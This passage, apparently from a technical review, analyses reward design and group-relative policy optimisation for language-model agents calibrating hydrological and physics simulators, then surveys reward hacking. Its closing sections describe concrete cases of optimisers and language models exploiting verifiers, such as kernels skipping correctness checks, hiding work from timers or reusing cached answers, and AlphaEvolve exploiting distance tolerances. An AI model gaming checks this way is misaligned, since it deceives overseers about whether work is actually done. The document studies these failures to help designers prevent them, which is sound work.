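In the last row, the rollout with the terrible guess leads by 17.4 points, far more than all the other terms combined could make up. The terminal clip was meant to keep scores like −17 out of training, but this term would bring them back as a bonus. A policy could then learn to start with absurd parameters and correct them. A fixed B₀ does not fully solve the problem. If the default parameters score −17 in a difficult basin, the sum of changes there can range from 0 to 18, while the clipped NSE ranges only from −1 to 1.

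These incentives follow from the formula as printed, and the code may define the terms differently. Li and colleagues do not report a policy that delays its improvements, repeats simulations or starts badly on purpose, but the published results don't establish whether HydroAgent learned to do any of these. HydroAgent used all 50 turns on every test gauge, with 12 to 17 simulations each, but it never reached 0.8075, so it could not have finished early. The untrained model ran 13 to 16 simulations, so reinforcement learning did not noticeably increase the number.

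### Why the improvement bonus is there

Li and colleagues call the improvement bonus the key inductive bias of the design, because it trains the model to keep iterating until it can't improve, as a hydrologist would. After SFT, the model ran only one to four simulations per episode and stopped after 11 to 16 turns. It had learned to imitate the form of an expert's session but not to revise its guesses. After reinforcement learning, it used the full budget again, and its average NSE over the four gauges rose from −4.79 to 0.20.

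Their tests of nine larger commercial models also suggested that persistence helps. On the main test gauge, the three best models used an average of 17.7 of the 20 available rounds, while the other six averaged fewer than six. But more rounds did not always mean a much higher score. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.667 after all 20 rounds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.627 after one. Persistence is only worth rewarding if it improves the calibration, but the bonus as printed rewards it even when it doesn't.

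The penalty for malformed calls is easier to defend. The SFT-only model made four of them in every test episode. At 0.5 each, they would subtract 2.0 from the reward, which is the full range of the clipped NSE, so early training probably put more weight on correct tool calls than on hydrology. That order makes sense because a model has to call the simulator before it can learn from it. The trained model made no malformed calls in the test.

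### A repaired version

The faults can be removed without giving up the goal of persistence. One option is

$$R = \begin{cases} -1.5 & \text{no valid evaluation} \\ c + 0.1\,h + 0.05\,q - 0.05\min(n_{\mathrm{bad}},4) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As before, c is the clipped NSE* and h equals 1 if the rollout passes the target. The number of malformed calls is n_bad. The persistence score q equals 1 if the rollout reaches the target. Otherwise q is the number of different parameter settings the policy evaluated, divided by 10 and capped at 1. There are no turn rewards.

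Under this formula, the three-cycle rollout earns 0.82 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.97 and the sixteen-cycle rollout earns 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65. Reaching the target early no longer reduces the reward, because success brings the full persistence score. Repeating a simulation earns nothing, and persistence cannot make up for losing more than 0.05 in NSE. The worst valid episode scores about −1.2, so even a very poor calibration with several malformed calls scores higher than an empty episode. The first guess affects the reward only if it is the best one.

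The reward still favors further attempts, because NSE* is the best score of the episode and another attempt can raise it but not lower it. But the explicit bonus for persistence is now small, so a model that stops after one simulation may take longer to learn to continue than it would under the original formula. A designer could start with a larger weight on q and reduce it to 0.05 once most rollouts use several simulations.

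If the starting policy often scores below −1, the clipped NSE can be replaced with

$$\frac{\mathrm{NSE}^\star}{2-\mathrm{NSE}^\star}$$

which is 1/(2 − NSE*) stretched to run from −1 to 1. It equals zero at an NSE of zero, as the clipped score does, but gives −0.41 at −1.41 and −0.53 at −2.27, two results that the clip makes identical. It also brings back the preference for risky policies described above, so it suits the early part of training better than the end.

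## Training with group-relative policy optimisation

Each rollout receives a numerical reward, but the trainer can't judge the rollout from that number alone, because an NSE of 0.5 may be excellent on one river and poor on another. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) therefore samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares their rewards. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced it for mathematics problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and both HydroAgent and RLVP use it.

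### One update, step by step

The trainer takes a prompt x, such as a basin to calibrate, and samples a group of G rollouts y₁, …, y_G from the current policy, π_old. The verifier gives rollout i a reward r_i. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage means that the rollout beat the group's average. Every token in the rollout, meaning every word or piece of a word that the policy wrote, gets the same advantage. The trainer then changes the weights θ to increase

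$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over prompts and sampled groups, and |y_i| is the number of tokens in rollout i. The ratio ρ_{i,t} is the probability of token t under the new policy divided by its probability under π_old, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The constant ε limits how much an update can gain from changing that ratio, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty D.

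Suppose ε is 0.2. For a rollout with a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once a token is 20% more likely than it was when the rollout was sampled, so making the token even more likely brings no further gain. For a negative advantage, the objective stops rising once the token is 20% less likely. The objective uses the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so a token whose probability has moved the wrong way still receives a gradient. This clipping applies to the probability ratio and is separate from clipping the reward.

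The penalty compares the policy with a frozen reference model π_ref, usually the model at the start of reinforcement learning. With q as the token's probability under π_ref divided by its probability under the policy,

$$D = q - \log q - 1$$

which is 0 when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If the policy makes a token twice as likely as the reference does, D is 0.19. Averaged over tokens that the policy samples, q is 1, so only the average of −log q remains, and that is the KL divergence.

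The effect of ratio clipping depends on how many times the trainer updates the policy before sampling again. Shao and colleagues made one update per batch, so every ratio was exactly 1 and the clipping never took effect. The settings that Li and colleagues list for HydroAgent also imply one update per batch, if the trainer goes through each batch once, so the KL penalty is probably the main restraint on the policy there. RLVP splits its batches of 48 prompts into three parts, so the policy has already changed a little by the second and third updates, and clipping can take effect.

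An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses the same clipped ratio but trains a second network, the value network, to predict the reward still to come from each point in a rollout. That network is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because in language tasks the reward usually arrives only at the last token. GRPO replaces the value network with a simpler baseline, the group's mean reward.

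That baseline takes no extra memory, but it is noisy. With G rollouts, its standard error is the standard deviation of the rewards divided by √G, which is 35% of the standard deviation for the 8 rollouts in HydroAgent and RLVP and 12.5% for the 64 in *DeepSeekMath*. A larger group reduces the noise but requires more simulations, so GRPO's saving in graphics memory is partly offset by extra simulator work. This matters less for HydroAgent, which has only ten training basins that any method would have to revisit many times.

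### Eight calibrations of one river

If the NSE is the whole reward, a group of eight rollouts might score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.65, 0.7 and −17.5. The mean is then −1.73 and the standard deviation is 5.96. If the verifier clips the last score to −1, the mean becomes 0.33 and the standard deviation becomes 0.52.

| NSE | Advantage, unclipped | Advantage, clipped at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | −0.25 |
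| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 (twice) | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| −17.5 | −2.64 | −2.54 |

Without clipping, the seven usable calibrations get nearly the same advantage. The update trains the policy to avoid the disastrous run but barely to prefer a run at 0.7 to one at 0.2. It also makes the run at 0.2 more likely, although six of the other seven runs scored higher. With clipping, the run at 0.2 gets a negative advantage, and the best run gets more than five times the advantage of the run at 0.4.

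The bad run gets about the same advantage in both columns because a single rollout's advantage can't exceed √(G − 1) in size, which is 2.65 for a group of eight. Dividing by the group's standard deviation therefore prevents the outlier from producing an enormous gradient. But the outlier also shrinks the differences among the other seven advantages, which all approach 0.38 as its reward falls without limit.

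A higher floor would separate the usable runs even more. If the verifier clipped scores at 0, the advantages of these runs would range from −1.12 to 1.07. But a higher floor also gives more of the poor runs the same score, and a group in which every run scores the same provides no training signal.

HydroAgent's reward has other terms, so a group whose NSE values are all below −1 can still change the policy. Suppose the eight rollouts in such a group differ only in how many evaluations they made, each of which adds 0.02 to the reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation scales up these small differences, so the update favours more evaluations as strongly as it would otherwise favour better calibration. A small coefficient limits a term's influence only when a larger term also varies within the group.

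### Ties, near-ties and noise

Shifting or rescaling all the rewards in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, so on a single gauge, a reward of minus the squared error would produce the same updates as the unclipped NSE.

Because of the same invariance, tiny score differences can affect training as much as large ones. If four runs score 0.701 and four score 0.703, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0.2 and 0.7. A difference of 0.002 is not meaningful on a two-month gauge record, and a parallel simulator may vary by that much between identical runs.

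If the true scores in a group have a standard deviation σ and the simulator adds independent noise with a standard deviation s, the correlation between the measured and true scores is about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}$$

With noise of 0.001 and a true spread of 0.25, this is almost exactly 1. With a true spread of 0.001 it is 0.71, and with no true spread it is 0. The advantages are equally large in all three cases. Plesner and colleagues likewise attribute the differences between their noise patterns partly to normalisation within each group.

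However, magnifying small differences can also help. RLVP's accuracy factor gives a program with an nRMSE of 0.3 a reward of only 0.0025, and one with 0.6 almost nothing. If one program in a group of eight has an nRMSE of 0.3 and the other seven have 0.6, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the more accurate program an advantage of about 2.65. GRPO can therefore learn from rewards that look negligible on a plot, as long as the differences are real.

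One remedy is to keep the division but add a larger constant to the denominator than the small one Cai and colleagues use to avoid dividing by zero. For NSE scores, a constant of 0.05 would shrink the advantages in the near-tie from 1 to 0.02, while those in a group split evenly between 0.2 and 0.7 would fall only from 1 to 0.83. The designer then has to choose a scale below which differences don't matter, but a hydrologist can probably make that choice more easily than most others about the reward. The same constant would suppress RLVP's useful small rewards, so this remedy suits calibration better than solver writing.

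### Dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") that removes the division by the group's standard deviation, so the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. They were working with pass/fail rewards and objected that the division gives extra weight to prompts the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

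The mathematics behind this is short. If a rollout passes with probability p, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)). In a large group, dividing by it changes the direction of the update from the gradient of p to

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) sets out. Each prompt's gradient gets a weight of 2 at p = 0.5, 3 at p = 1/8 and 10 at p = 0.01.

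GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives almost-decided prompts more relative influence, but still less than evenly split ones. In a group of eight with seven passes, the average size of an advantage is 0.66, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. Without the division, the figures would be 0.22 and 0.50, so the division raises the lopsided group's influence from 44% of the even group's to 66%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore overstates the effect when it describes GRPO as "shouting loudest" about prompts that are almost decided.

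For a graded score, the division weights each basin's gain in mean NSE by one over the spread of its rollouts' scores. Raising the NSE by 0.01 on a basin where the rollouts vary by 0.02 counts as much as raising it by 0.1 where they vary by 0.2. This weighting can be a bias or a benefit, depending on why the spreads differ. If a basin's scores vary little because the policy has already calibrated it well, the extra weight is wasted. If some basins naturally produce wider ranges of NSE than others, the division stops them from dominating training.

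Without the division, the near-tie gets advantages of ±0.001 and causes no trouble. But outliers become a bigger problem. In the group of eight, the unclipped disaster would get an advantage of −15.8 instead of −2.64, so Dr. GRPO depends more on a bounded reward. With clipping, the advantages run from −1.33 to 0.37. Dr. GRPO is closely related to an older method that compares each rollout with the mean of the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that the two differ only by a factor of G/(G − 1), or 8/7 for a group of eight.

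Dr. GRPO also removes the factor 1/|y_i| from the objective, which divides a rollout's advantage among its tokens. With this factor, a failed attempt of 5,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a failed attempt of 500 gets, so the policy can learn to make its failed attempts longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that removing the factor stopped wrong answers from growing ever longer without reducing reasoning performance. Cai and colleagues include the factor in their formula, but their code averages over all tokens instead, which gives tokens in long and short attempts equal weight.

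### Resampling and whole-sequence ratios

DAPO, another 2025 variant, discards groups whose rewards are all the same and samples new prompts until the batch is full. Prabhudesai and colleagues used this method in Sim2Reason, where a strict pass/fail test produces many such groups. Replacing them mainly requires generating more text, because one simulation supplies the answer for every rollout on a question.

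In HydroAgent, the trainer would have to run all the simulations for a group before it could identify the group as uninformative. If a share u of groups is uninformative, filling a batch takes 1/(1 − u) times as many simulations, or twice as many when u is one half. Because exact ties are rare with graded scores, the trainer would need to discard any group whose scores have less than a minimum spread, such as 0.01. This rule would also tend to remove basins on which every run is terrible, so the designer should record which basins the trainer drops.

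Sim2Reason also replaces GRPO's token-by-token ratios with one ratio for the whole response, following group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO, 2025). The verifier judges the whole response, so it makes some sense to limit the change in the whole response's probability. As Prabhudesai and colleagues print it, the ratio is

$$\rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

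This ratio is a product over tokens, so it grows quickly with length. If each of 4,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the ratio is 55. GSPO normally takes the |y_i|-th root, which brings it back to 1.001. The drawback of a single ratio is that clipping applies to the whole rollout, so it can miss large changes in the probabilities of a few tokens when thousands of others changed little. None of this would matter in HydroAgent if it makes only one update per batch, because the ratio would then be 1 and clipping would have no effect.

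### Normalising each reward term separately

HydroAgent adds its reward terms and then normalises the sum. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can hide how much better one rollout did than another. Suppose a task has two pass/fail rewards and the trainer samples two rollouts. If the first passes neither test and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but dividing by the standard deviation makes the two cases identical.

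Their method normalises each reward within the group first and adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_{k} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

where r_{k,i} is rollout i's score on reward k, the mean and standard deviation run over the group, and w_k is a weight. Passing both tests now earns twice the advantage of passing one. A last step normalises the advantages across the whole batch, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Training sometimes failed to converge without it.

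In tool-calling tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached a higher format reward (0 or 1) and a higher correctness reward (−3 to 3) than GRPO over five runs. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, matched the gains in correctness but failed to converge on the format reward. In a mathematics task with a length limit, the correctness score began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. The experiments cover tool calling, mathematics and code, but no physical simulator.

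For simulator rewards, normalising each reward term separately cancels the designer's coefficients. HydroAgent's coefficient of 0.02 for each evaluation would disappear in the division, and the number of evaluations would matter as much as the NSE unless the designer put the 0.02 back as a weight.

Separate normalisation can also undo a gate. Suppose that out of eight RLVP programs, four crash, three return an array of zeros and one is accurate. If the reward is the product of validity and accuracy, the programs that return zeros score almost nothing and get an advantage of −0.38. If validity and accuracy are normalised separately, the same programs get +1 for running and −0.38 for accuracy, a total of +0.62 before the batch step. This restores the incentive to write programs that run but return useless output, which the product was meant to remove.

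When one reward is much easier to earn than another, Liu, Dong and colleagues count the easy reward only if the hard one passes a threshold. They found that changing the rewards' weights often left the model optimising the easy reward, while this condition made it focus on the hard one. For HydroAgent, a designer could reward tool calls only when the calibration has improved.

### The starting policy

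GRPO can only make existing behaviour more or less likely. With a pass/fail reward, a group of eight rollouts has an 8% chance of containing at least one success if the policy succeeds 1% of the time, and an 83% chance if it succeeds 20% of the time. Both simulator studies first train the policy to imitate good examples, which is meant to raise its success rate enough that rollouts in the same group earn different rewards.

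In RLVP, before any training, 6% of the programs from the 3-billion-parameter model ran and returned a valid output, compared with 17% for the 7-billion model and 32% for the 14-billion one. The two smaller models solved no test cases. The imitation stage was a single pass over 2,048 examples.

HydroAgent's case for imitation training before GRPO is weaker. Li and colleagues write that early pilots ruled out starting from the untuned model because it made too many malformed tool calls. But in their published test, the untuned model made one malformed call in four episodes, while the imitation-trained model made sixteen. The pilots may have used the training software, whose tool format differs from the test environment's, which would explain the discrepancy. The untuned model also ran plenty of simulations with varied results, and variation is all GRPO needs when scores are graded. Running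 GRPO from the untuned model would show how much the imitation stage contributes, but Li and colleagues do not report such a run.

### How tightly to hold the policy

| | KL coefficient β |
|---|---|
| HydroAgent | 0.2 |
| DeepSeekMath | 0.04 |
| RLVP | 0.001 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that rule-based rewards make the penalty unnecessary, because a rule stays valid however far the policy moves, unlike a learned reward model. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

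HydroAgent's results suggest the opposite. With penalty coefficients below 0.2, the policy drifted into degenerate text by about step 40. CREST scored the calibrations as reliably as before, so an unreliable reward was probably not the cause. The simulator scores the parameters and does not directly score the sentences around them, so the reward does little to keep those sentences readable. The penalty also makes the policy slower to find persistent errors in a verifier, which rules and simulators have too.

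The formula from *CriticHack* gives a rough estimate of how much the penalty limits the policy. If advantages stayed fixed during training, the best policy under the penalty would multiply each rollout's probability by a factor proportional to e^(A/β), where A is the rollout's advantage and β is the penalty's weight. At β = 0.2, if one rollout's advantage is one unit higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities could grow by a factor of about 150. At β = 0.001, that factor is e^1000, so the penalty sets no practical limit.

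Other settings may explain why such a small coefficient was enough for RLVP. It used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights, limiting how much training can change the model. HydroAgent trained all the weights. It also sampled more randomly and gave a small bonus for keeping the policy's choices spread out, which may have encouraged odd tokens. RLVP averaged each step over 48 prompts and HydroAgent over 4, so HydroAgent's updates were noisier. For a new project, watching the generated text and the divergence would be better than copying either coefficient.

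A strong penalty for moving away from the reference model can also preserve that model's faults. HydroAgent's reference model is the imitation-trained one, which gave up early, so the penalty pulled the policy back towards that behaviour at every update. The reward favoured continuing, and its effect was strong enough to outweigh the penalty.

### Credit across a fifty-turn episode

In RLVP, a rollout is one program, and every token in it gets the program's advantage. This is crude, because correct import statements get the same penalty as a line with a missing minus sign, but a program works or fails as a whole. A HydroAgent episode is instead a series of decisions with feedback between them, and Li and colleagues do not specify how the trainer assigns the episode's rewards to tokens.

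The simplest scheme gives all the policy's tokens in an episode the same advantage, based on the episode's total reward. Suppose the policy raises the soil-water capacity in turn 3 and the NSE climbs from 0.2 to 0.6. In turn 30 it changes the channel speed and the NSE falls to −5. The episode keeps its best score of 0.6, which is above the group's average, so both decisions become more likely. Over many rollouts, training should favour the good decision, but slowly. If 50 turns contribute independently and equally to the variance in scores, each turn's contribution has a correlation of only 1/√50, or 0.14, with the total.

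Shao and colleagues also describe a version of GRPO that uses a reward for each step. It normalises each step reward using the mean and standard deviation of all step rewards in the group. Each token then gets the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onwards, so later decisions no longer get credit for earlier gains. A learned model supplied the step rewards in their mathematics experiments, but a change in NSE could be used instead.

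This version can penalise longer episodes. Suppose one rollout gains 0.5 in a single step and another gains 0.1 in each of five steps, so both gain 0.5 in total. The mean over the six steps is 0.167 and the standard deviation is 0.149, so the single step normalises to 2.24 and each small step to −0.45. The first tokens of the two rollouts then get advantages of 2.24 and −2.24. Whenever the average step reward is positive, each extra step with a below-average gain counts against the rollout. Calibration usually proceeds by many small gains, so this penalty discourages the repeated refinement that the policy is supposed to learn.

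Comparing rollouts turn by turn is also unreliable, because their situations diverge. The group's mean is a fair baseline at the start, when all rollouts share the same prompt. By turn 20, one rollout may have reached an NSE of 0.65 with little left to gain, while another is still at −3 and can improve by several points with one sensible change. If each turn is scored by the gain still to come, the better rollout scores lower. A value network could estimate a separate baseline for each situation, but GRPO omits one to save memory. For long episodes with simulations that take a lot of compute, a value network might be worth the extra memory.

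### The cost of simulator calls

| | HydroAgent | RLVP |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per batch | 32 | 384 |
| Rollouts in the whole run | about 2,900 by step 90 | 204,800 |
| Hardware | 4 H100 processors | 8 H200 processors |
| Processor-hours | about 180 | about 190 to 380 |

Li and colleagues tested the model saved at step 90, which took about 45 hours to train at half an hour per step. RLVP produced about 70 times as many rollouts in a similar amount of processor time. If training episodes ran as many simulations as test episodes, 12 to 17 each, HydroAgent's 2,900 rollouts required between 35,000 and 49,000 runs of CREST.

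Training time depends on whether the simulations must run in sequence, as well as on how many there are. RLVP's programs don't depend on each other, so its 16 workers can score them in any order while the model generates more. In HydroAgent, the policy needs each simulation's result to choose the next parameters, so the simulations in an episode must run one after another. Fourteen one-minute simulations take 14 minutes, and the update can't start until the slowest of the 32 episodes finishes. More processors would let more episodes run at once but wouldn't shorten any of them.

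## How policies exploit the simulator and the checking code

GRPO makes above-average rollouts more likely, whatever the reason for their scores. A calibration may beat the rest of its group because it describes the river better or because it triggers a bug in the simulator. Optimisers were already exploiting simulators in the 1990s, and recent experiments show language models exploiting their verifiers too. Gupta and Joshi note that many researchers nonetheless assumed that rewards computed by a program would be hard to game.

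### What makes a proxy hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its expected proxy score. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Moving from π′ to π then raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward.

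Their example is a robot that cleans three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, switching from one set of rooms to another can never raise the proxy score while lowering the true reward, so leaving out the kitchen is harmless. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner would prefer the latter. Roughly, a proxy can safely omit things that together matter no more than any single thing it includes.

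Even that safety disappears once policies can choose at random. Suppose three calibrations have proxy scores of 0, 0.6 and 1, and their true usefulness is 0, 0.4 and 1. The proxy ranks them correctly. But a policy that proposes the worst and the best half the time each averages 0.5 on both measures. Compared with always proposing the middle calibration, it has higher usefulness (0.5 against 0.4) but a lower proxy score (0.5 against 0.6). Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all random policies, a proxy that distinguishes between policies at all is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does. A language model is a random policy, although its weights can't produce every possible distribution.

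By this standard practically every simulator reward is hackable, so the definition can't help a designer choose between them. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict one in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It starts from a proxy r̃ that correlates with the true reward r under a reference policy π_ref, and calls the proxy hackable if

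$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where π*_r̃ is the policy with the highest proxy score. The three calibrations pass this test, because the one with the best proxy score is also the most useful. For someone training a model, this is closer to the practical question of whether optimisation could leave the policy worse than it was at the start.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured how the true reward changes as the optimiser gets stronger. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and trained networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Under five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the optimiser got stronger. In four of those cases, it fell suddenly once the network passed a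 certain size, with little warning.

In one traffic task, the goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks merged a car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and merging would leave all 21 cars driving at 28 metres per second. If the merging car instead stays stopped on the ramp and the others keep driving at 30, the average speed rises to 28.6, but the stopped car never completes its commute.

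Longer training and finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward in some tasks. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly positively correlated, so checking the correlation before training might well have missed the flaw. Pan and colleagues wrote these proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often rewards fail in practice.

NSE has the same kind of fault. The simulator and the formula both work as intended, but wrongly damped floods still score higher. Other exploits depend on mistakes in the physics, the problems or the checking code, which are harder to anticipate because they are unintentional.

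### Errors in physics and numerics

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the definition by Skalse and colleagues to simulators. The reward stays the same, but the simulator and the real environment respond differently to the policy's actions. The simulator is exploitable if one policy has a higher expected reward than another in the simulator but a lower one in reality. On large sets of policies, almost every inexact simulator is exploitable. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues could guarantee that some useful unhackable proxy exists, but the 2026 paper finds no such guarantee for simulators. This is partly because expected reward is linear in the reward function but nonlinear in the simulator's transition probabilities, so small errors in the physics can combine in complicated ways over many steps.

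*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such exploits from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly copies the best candidates and changes the copies at random, so it can find a bug in the simulator without understanding the simulator.

In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of blocks and selected them for swimming speed. His simulator used Euler's method, which treats velocity and force as constant during each time step. For a part that swings back and forth with angular frequency ω, one Euler step of length h changes the energy E to

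$$E_{\text{new}} = (1+\omega^2h^2)\,E.$$

The error is small when the motion is slow. At ωh = 0.01, the energy grows by about 10% over 1,000 steps, but at ωh = 0.1 it grows by a factor of about 21,000. Creatures in water also lose energy to drag, but the same kind of error explains why some of the creatures Sims observed moved quickly through the water by twitching small body parts very fast. The integration method had created the energy that propelled them.

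When Sims selected for jumping, creatures learned to knock two of their own corners together, which triggered a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air. In later work on soft robots, large time steps let a robot sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed it out with an unrealistic force, and the robot used the push to move.

Reinforcement learning agents find similar bugs. In the game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock kept running. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment on a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah. A better optimiser discovered cartwheeling and scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator.

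These anecdotes show that optimisers can find numerical errors, but not how often they do. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 of their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising. No one has reported that HydroAgent found a numerical error in CREST. The parameter ranges make this less likely but do not rule it out, since a simulator can also produce numerical errors at permitted settings.

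A system can exploit rounding and tolerances in checking code even when the task involves no physics. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and an automatic evaluator scores each version. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Terence Tao, a co-author, described an exploit on his blog in November 2025. The task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The verifier treated distances as equal if they differed by less than a very small tolerance, so AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place. If four corners sit within a billionth of a unit of each other, their distances from any corner elsewhere also differ by at most about a billionth, and the verifier counts them as equal.

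Tao wrote that designing a verifier without such loopholes took considerable human effort. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also uses AlphaEvolve, similarly makes the mathematician responsible for ensuring that the score reflects the intended mathematics. In its introductory example, a program proposes the centres of circles, and the score is their radius. The evaluator can subtract a small penalty for numerical instability.

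Drug design has an equivalent problem with docking programs, which place a molecule in a protein's binding pocket and estimate how strongly it would bind. Many add up estimated attractions between nearby atoms. A larger molecule can make more contacts, so an optimiser can improve the score by adding atoms until the molecule is too large and greasy to work as a drug, or too hard to synthesise. *DOCKSTRING* (García-Ortegón et al., 2022) therefore adds a penalty to its docking benchmarks for molecules that do not resemble known drugs. Docking programs rank ordinary candidates reasonably well, but the optimiser searches outside that range, as it does with a learned reward model.

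### Generated problems with shortcut solutions

Sim2Reason's reward checks only whether the final number is within 5% of the simulated answer, so a policy can earn the reward even if its physics is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite work that traces the weakness of verifiable rewards to rewarding answers without checking how the model reached them.

A pulley problem shows how a wrong simplification can give the right number. A 5-kilogram block hangs on one side of a fixed pulley. On the other side hangs a second, nearly weightless pulley with masses m₁ and m₂ on either end of its string. The second pulley and its load pull on the first string like a single body of mass

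$$m_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{4m_1m_2}{m_1+m_2},$$

and the 5-kilogram block accelerates downwards at g(5 − m_eff)/(5 + m_eff). A model that ignores the second pulley would use m₁ + m₂ instead.

| m₁ and m₂ (kg) | Correct acceleration (m/s²) | Ignoring the second pulley | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 1.8 and 2.2 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 4.3% |
| 1 and 3 | 2.45 | 1.09 | 56% |

With equal masses the second pulley never turns, so the shortcut gives the exact answer. Prabhudesai and colleagues' filter catches such questions by simulating each scene again with one part removed or one joint made rigid. Fixing the second pulley in place doesn't change the answer in the first row, so the filter removes that question and keeps the one in the last row.

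The filter could miss the question in the middle row, with masses of 1.8 and 2.2. Prabhudesai and colleagues describe the filter as removing questions whose answer is unchanged when a part is removed. If that means exactly unchanged, this question stays in the training set, and the shortcut earns full reward because its error is below 5%. Using the reward's tolerance in the filter would fix this. The filter also tests removing only one part at a time, so it can miss a shortcut that ignores two parts whose effects cancel.

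The simulated answers can also depend on events that the question never mentions, such as a block hitting a pulley or falling off the edge of a plane. Prabhudesai and colleagues look for these in the recorded accelerations a. In a sliding window that starts at time t, they compute the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t, and cut the recording off at t if any value in the window satisfies

$$|a_i - \mu_t| \ge 5\,\sigma_t.$$

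A window with fewer than 26 values would never trigger the cut, because a single value among n can't lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from their mean. The same limit applies to advantages in a GRPO group. Without such a check, the answer key would penalise correct reasoning about the scene in the question.

### Mistakes in the checking code

A verifier also contains ordinary software, and exploiting a bug in it can raise the reward more than any improvement in the task. Lehman and colleagues describe two cases from GenProg, a system that repairs programs by evolution. In one, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In the other, the tests compared each program's output with target files on disk. One evolved program deleted the target files, and the comparison code handled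 missing files in a way that gave that program and all its competitors perfect scores.

Language models that write fast code for graphics processors have found more technical exploits. An evaluation of such code, called a kernel, usually tests whether its output matches a reference and measures how long it takes to run. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote kernels with very large reported speed-ups. After outside users questioned the results, the company acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. For example, a kernel can return the right output without computing anything if the graphics processor reuses memory that still holds the reference answer.

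The timer can fail as well. A graphics processor runs work in separate queues, and a program can start a job in one without waiting for it to finish. CUDA-L1, a 2025 method that trains a language model on the measured speed of its kernels, reports that some kernels moved their work to extra queues while the timer measured only the main one. Others stored results from earlier runs and returned them when the same input appeared again. In both cases the code was legal and the time was accurate for the work the timer measured.

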